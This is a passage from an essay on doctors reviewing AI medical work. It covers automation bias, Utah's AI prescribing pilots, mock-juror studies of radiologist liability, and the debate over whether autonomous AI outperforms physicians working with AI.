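The doctor is likely to miss some of the AI's errors. Radiologists missed far more cancers when cancers were rare, and errors in a good AI's drafts are rare by definition. The doctor also sees the AI's answer before forming her own, which makes automation bias more likely. And she usually has little time to check the draft, because the arrangement is meant to save her time.

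Suppose two drafts in every 100 contain a harmful error. A doctor who spends three minutes on each draft and catches half the errors catches one every five hours. If she spends one minute on each and catches only a quarter, she catches one every three hours and 20 minutes. The faster review takes less time per error caught, but it lets through three errors in every 200 drafts instead of two.

Her approval rate would hardly show whether she was careful or hurried. If she never rejects a sound draft, she approves 99% of drafts when she is careful and 99.5% when she hurries. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the AI's renewals, so they evidently weren't signing everything, but this was early in a closely watched pilot. A clinic could test its reviewers by mixing in drafts with known errors and counting how many they sign, as long as it stops those drafts before they reach a patient.

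In Utah's later stages, a doctor's signature doesn't mean that a doctor has reviewed the request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but that physicians can approve refills "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the AI. A physician who uses the protocol vouches for the AI's rules and takes responsibility for a patient she may know nothing about.

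That still has some value, because it gives the patient someone to hold to account and the physician a reason to care whether the protocol is safe. Companies in the pilots must also insure themselves or carry malpractice cover that includes AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. However, the state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether software can lawfully prescribe.

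### How mock jurors assign blame

A doctor who signs off an AI's work can get into trouble by accepting a bad draft or rejecting a good one. The closest evidence on how a jury might see this comes from radiology, where lawsuits are a particular worry. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that 71.3% of malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged $344,197.

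Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025 in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Participants blamed the radiologist more if the AI had flagged the abnormality. In that case, 72.9% judged against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. Bernstein warned in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

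Radiologists got little protection in return when the AI had also missed the abnormality, according to the podcast Code & Cure. This gives a radiologist who uses AI a reason to accept its flags even when she thinks they are wrong. Accepting a false flag means an unnecessary test for the patient, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, while rejecting a correct one leaves a record that the software flagged an abnormality she dismissed. Accepting flags for legal protection could do a good deal of harm in screening, since nearly all the AI flags that the London panels rejected were false alarms.

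AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told how often the AI makes mistakes. This is reasonable, because a flag from software that raises many false alarms is weaker evidence that the radiologist was careless.

### When the order protects the doctor

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure affects blame. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026, and an earlier version is available as *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist concluded there was no bleeding. Doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug, and the patient suffered irreversible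 brain damage.

In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the AI's result. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care:

| | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| One reading, with AI | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| One reading without AI, then one with it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

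The radiologist's mistake, the available AI result and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions, so the 22-point difference came entirely from how participants saw the procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that two readings look like deliberate professional judgment, whereas a single reading with AI may look like passive deference. Deference doesn't describe this case well, because the radiologist overruled the AI, but an unaided first reading may show that she took the case seriously.

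These participants responded to a short written case, and jurors in a real trial would have far more to consider. Nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

Even so, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business in *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings can help a hospital decide whether to tell its doctors to follow a certain workflow. A hospital worried about lawsuits would have its radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's output and again afterward. Bernstein and colleagues expect this to improve accuracy by reducing anchoring and automation bias, but their experiment didn't measure accuracy. Reading twice may also take longer.

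Having the doctor answer before seeing the AI's answer protects the doctor but could sometimes be worse for patients, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer may ignore good advice, as the veterinary radiologists did. But a doctor who saw the AI's answer first and overruled it when it was right would be in the position that the mock jurors judged most harshly.

Doctors who sign off an AI's consultation are in much the same position, since they see its diagnosis before forming their own. A reviewer of AMIE's cases could read the transcript and write down her diagnosis before opening the draft. She would then have her own opinion to check the draft against, and if jurors reasoned as they did about the brain scan, this would also protect her in court. The extra step would probably reduce the 40% time saving expected from the arrangement.

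## The argument for leaving the doctor out

The doctors who edited AMIE's notes made its diagnoses worse more often than they made them better. If that is typical, some patients would be better off if nobody edited the AI's work. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made a general argument of this kind in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports, it has two premises and a conclusion:

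1. AI alone already outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who can correct it makes the results worse.
3. So for these tasks, AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors do, with or without AI.

Emanuel and his coauthors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose skill, which would widen the gap between doctors and AI.

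The second premise applies only where AI is better, so the argument's proponents make an exception for radiology. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, and the proponents accept that radiologists and AI work best together. They also leave out surgery, childbirth and other work that robots can't yet do.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The physician Vinay Prasad replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. If he is right, that is a reason to read those essays more carefully too.

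### Whether AI alone beats doctors

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from a study in *Science*. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians worked from the written record at three points in each patient's visit and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the AI. Converted from percentages, the number of patients whose list contained the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, was:

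| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| On admission to a ward | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The AI's lead was largest when patients arrived, when the record contained the least information. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. Two physicians at one hospital are also a small sample.

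These were real records that nobody had rewritten to suit the AI, but hospital staff had still questioned and examined the patients and written down what they found. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out that the task was to give a second opinion, which is much narrower than treating an emergency patient. Wei Xing, also quoted, notes that the study didn't look at which kinds of patients the AI got wrong.

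Brodeur and colleagues also gave an early version of o1 the written cases from both GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues. On the treatment cases, o1's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using their ordinary resources. Longer answers had earned more credit in the original trial, so thoroughness may account for some of o1's lead. On the six diagnosis cases, o1 scored 97%, compared with 74% for physicians without AI, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

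In another set of cases, the researchers counted the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and the AI was not significantly better than the physicians. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the title of the version in *Science* does not include "superhuman".

In other comparisons in the essay, doctors did worse than AI. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters judged that AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. As in the later AMIE study, the patients were actors and the conversations took place by text. In another study, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, who saw only 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%.

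Test conditions can greatly affect how AI compares with doctors, as a test of Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator shows. The system has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. It starts with a little information about a patient and requests more before settling on a diagnosis. On 56 difficult cases, it was right about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

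Microsoft's latest results, published in *Science* in October 2026, are fairer because the generalists could look things up. The system diagnosed 83% of complex cases correctly, compared with 36% for the generalists, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The AI was right 2.3 times as often as the doctors, down from four times in the earlier results. Access to reference materials may not explain the whole drop, since the tests may have differed in other ways. The 47-point lead is still very large, but the cases were simulated, and in practice a generalist who was stuck would call a specialist.

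The essay also cites a randomized trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that advantage may come from how often the AI could check on patients, since a clinic that sees someone every few weeks will be slow to adjust a dose however good its doctors' judgment is.

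Emanuel and his coauthors dismiss the meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the first GPT-4 trial, which epocrates lists among the evidence for their second premise.

The first premise is true of much of diagnosis on written cases, and probably more so than these figures suggest, because stronger models have replaced all the ones tested. But written cases don't test whether AI can collect the facts from a sick patient as well as it reasons about them, and that will stay unknown for the newer models until someone tests them on patients.

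### Whether a doctor makes a better AI worse

The main support for the second premise is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They count a human-AI team as having synergy only if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' *g* of 0.23, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

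The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a *g* of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. Teams still did better on average than people without AI, so these results are no argument against giving AI to a doctor who would otherwise work without it.

Medical Economics reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical, so most came from other fields. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the AI was an assistant: a person saw its output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The meta-analysis therefore can't show what happens when the AI reads independently, sorts the cases or gives its answer only when it disagrees.

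A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited in the essay, found that clinicians with AI did no better than AI alone. This finding is weaker than the second premise, which says that clinicians with AI do worse. If the two are equally accurate, adding a doctor takes time and money but doesn't harm the patient.

### How often the doctor's corrections are right

Emanuel gave the intuition behind the second premise in an interview (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). He said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Whether this is true depends on the loss and correction rates, because the doctor improves on the AI only if she fixes more answers than she spoils.

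At 99.9% accuracy, the AI makes 100 errors in 100,000 cases. A doctor who catches half of them but wrongly overrides one right answer in 2,000 adds about as many errors as she removes. Emanuel is almost certainly right at that level of accuracy. But o1 found between 67% and 82% of the diagnoses in the emergency department. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor who catches half its errors can wrongly override one right answer in nine and still reduce the total number of errors.

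So the second premise only summarizes the loss and correction rates that researchers have observed, mostly in one arrangement, and those rates can change.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a simple version of the condition for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor never changes an answer they agree on. Then the team is more accurate than either alone if and only if the doctor is right more than half the time when she overrides the AI.

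They then examined seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors answered unaided, saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. The loss and correction rates below come from their counts:

| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Loss rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 20% | 66% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 17% | 29% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 16% | 49% |
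| Endoscopy, inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 39% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 11% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 10% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 5% | 42% |

Emanuel and his coauthors would expect this pattern. In the first four rows, the AI did better than the doctors, and the doctors using it did worse than the AI alone. In the last three rows, the doctors did better than the AI, and doctors using the AI did better than either alone.

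The knee and ulcerative colitis studies show that a small difference in how doctors respond to the AI can change the result. In both, the AI was right about 80% of the time and the doctors corrected about two-thirds of its errors. But the knee radiologists rejected 20% of its correct answers, so they ended up less accurate than the AI, while the colitis readers rejected 10% and ended up more accurate. For small-bowel inflammation, doctors working with the AI gave only 21 fewer correct answers than the AI alone, out of 4,480.

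Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that most of the damage in the first four studies came from automation neglect, in which doctors reject the AI's correct answers. They instead call the results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Doctors whose first answer was wrong kept it, although the AI was right, in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, or 66%. Doctors whose first answer was right abandoned it for the AI's wrong one in 169 of 1,188 cases, or 14%. The knee radiologists would have beaten the AI if they had accepted 47 of the 238 corrections they turned down.

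That matters for the essay's conclusion because hospitals can work on doctors' stubbornness. Penda's clinical officers resolved more of the AI's alerts after coaching, and radiologists in an American hospital system rejected far fewer of the AI's positive results after a year. All seven studies also made the doctor commit to an answer first, which seems to make stubbornness worse in some settings. I would not rely too heavily on the exact rates, since five of the seven used a simulated AI whose errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

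### What doctors know and what they do with it

A doctor who lowers an AI's accuracy can still have knowledge that the AI lacks. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a formula to merge 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had written for 2,133 cases with lists from five language models. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians or groups of models. The physicians and the models made different kinds of errors, so each could compensate for the other's.

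In that study, a formula combined the physicians' and models' answers, so no physician could overrule a model. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiment, a formula that used both opinions did better than most radiologists. Both studies suggest that the doctor's opinion is useful but loses much of its value when she has to weigh it against the AI's herself. This weakens the step from the second premise to the conclusion, though not the premise itself, because a hospital could use the doctor's answer without letting her make the final decision. However, the models were older, and a doctor has less to add to a better model.

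RareLens, a system for rare diseases, poses a harder problem for those who want to keep the doctor involved. It combines answers from several language models using learned weights. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it with 23 physicians on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases. Success required getting four steps right: suspecting a rare disease, diagnosing it, choosing the treatment and predicting the outcome. The reported percentages work out to about three successes among the 371 patients for physicians alone, 37 for physicians with RareLens and 79 for RareLens alone.

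Most of the losses came early. Physicians alone suspected a rare disease in 37% of the patients who had one, physicians with the AI's help in 57%, and the AI alone in 78%. Missing a case at this stage means failing it, however good the later decisions might have been.

These results support both sides, depending on what a hospital can choose. If the law requires a doctor, RareLens raises the number of patients handled correctly from three to 37. If it doesn't, involving the doctor means 42 fewer patients are handled correctly. Chen and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that how a doctor gets the AI's help may matter as much as the AI's accuracy. Their physicians gave a full assessment before seeing the AI's, and the researchers suggest an AI that first gathers and organizes the information might help more.

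### Replies to the essay

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts much of the argument. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has curated the facts for it, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He has doubts about the curating and about everything else a doctor does. He compares doctors to a hotel doorman whose other services the hotel notices only after replacing him with an automatic door.

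Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case to it than when it received a written summary. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms from a script. A participant might type "bad headache" when the script said it was the worst of the patient's life, a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't address Wachter's more basic point that patients often don't know which details matter.

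Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better reply is a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to its recommendations then saw the patient. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians'. The study is much closer to practice than a written case, but it compares recommendations rather than patient outcomes, and physicians who can open an AI's advice don't always read it.

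They also compare medicine to driving, where they say cars with safety features and a human driver kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But Waymo can count crashes over many millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, and medicine has no such record for patients whom an AI has diagnosed and treated alone. The essay's other analogy is chess, where AI alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017. But a human chess player has no information about the board that the computer lacks, whereas a doctor can see and touch the patient.

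Several critics question whether AI's better scores would mean better outcomes for patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points to past efforts to improve hospital care, in which better scores on measurable tasks often did not lead to healthier patients. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which records improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. That trial tested clinicians using AI, so it is not direct evidence about AI alone.

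The professional bodies reject this conclusion. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement makes fewer errors.

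Whyte also raises a more substantial objection, doubting that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. The AMA's August 2026 framework makes doctors responsible for weighing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, develop this argument in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but argue that only a person can accept the risk of a treatment decision and answer for the outcome. Rodman was a senior author of the *Science* study of o1, so he is unlikely to be underrating the technology.

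Their argument supports keeping a doctor for the treatment decision, but it doesn't show that she should be able to overrule the AI on diagnoses it gets right more often than she does. She could accept the diagnosis and still decide with the patient whether an operation is worth the risk. The AMA's position is also a little awkward. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. If the law moves more of that responsibility to hospitals and AI companies, a doctor's presence adds less to accountability.

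Prasad doubts that the need for human contact protects doctors' jobs as they are now. He thinks an oncologist might spend 5% of the week on long end-of-life conversations, and that a nurse or another doctor could have many of them. He would answer the doorman comparison by keeping the doorman's other services but having someone else provide them.

The direct test would be to randomly assign patients to an AI alone or to a doctor using the same AI, and compare their outcomes. Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics. He says such studies are hard to run because of a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment.
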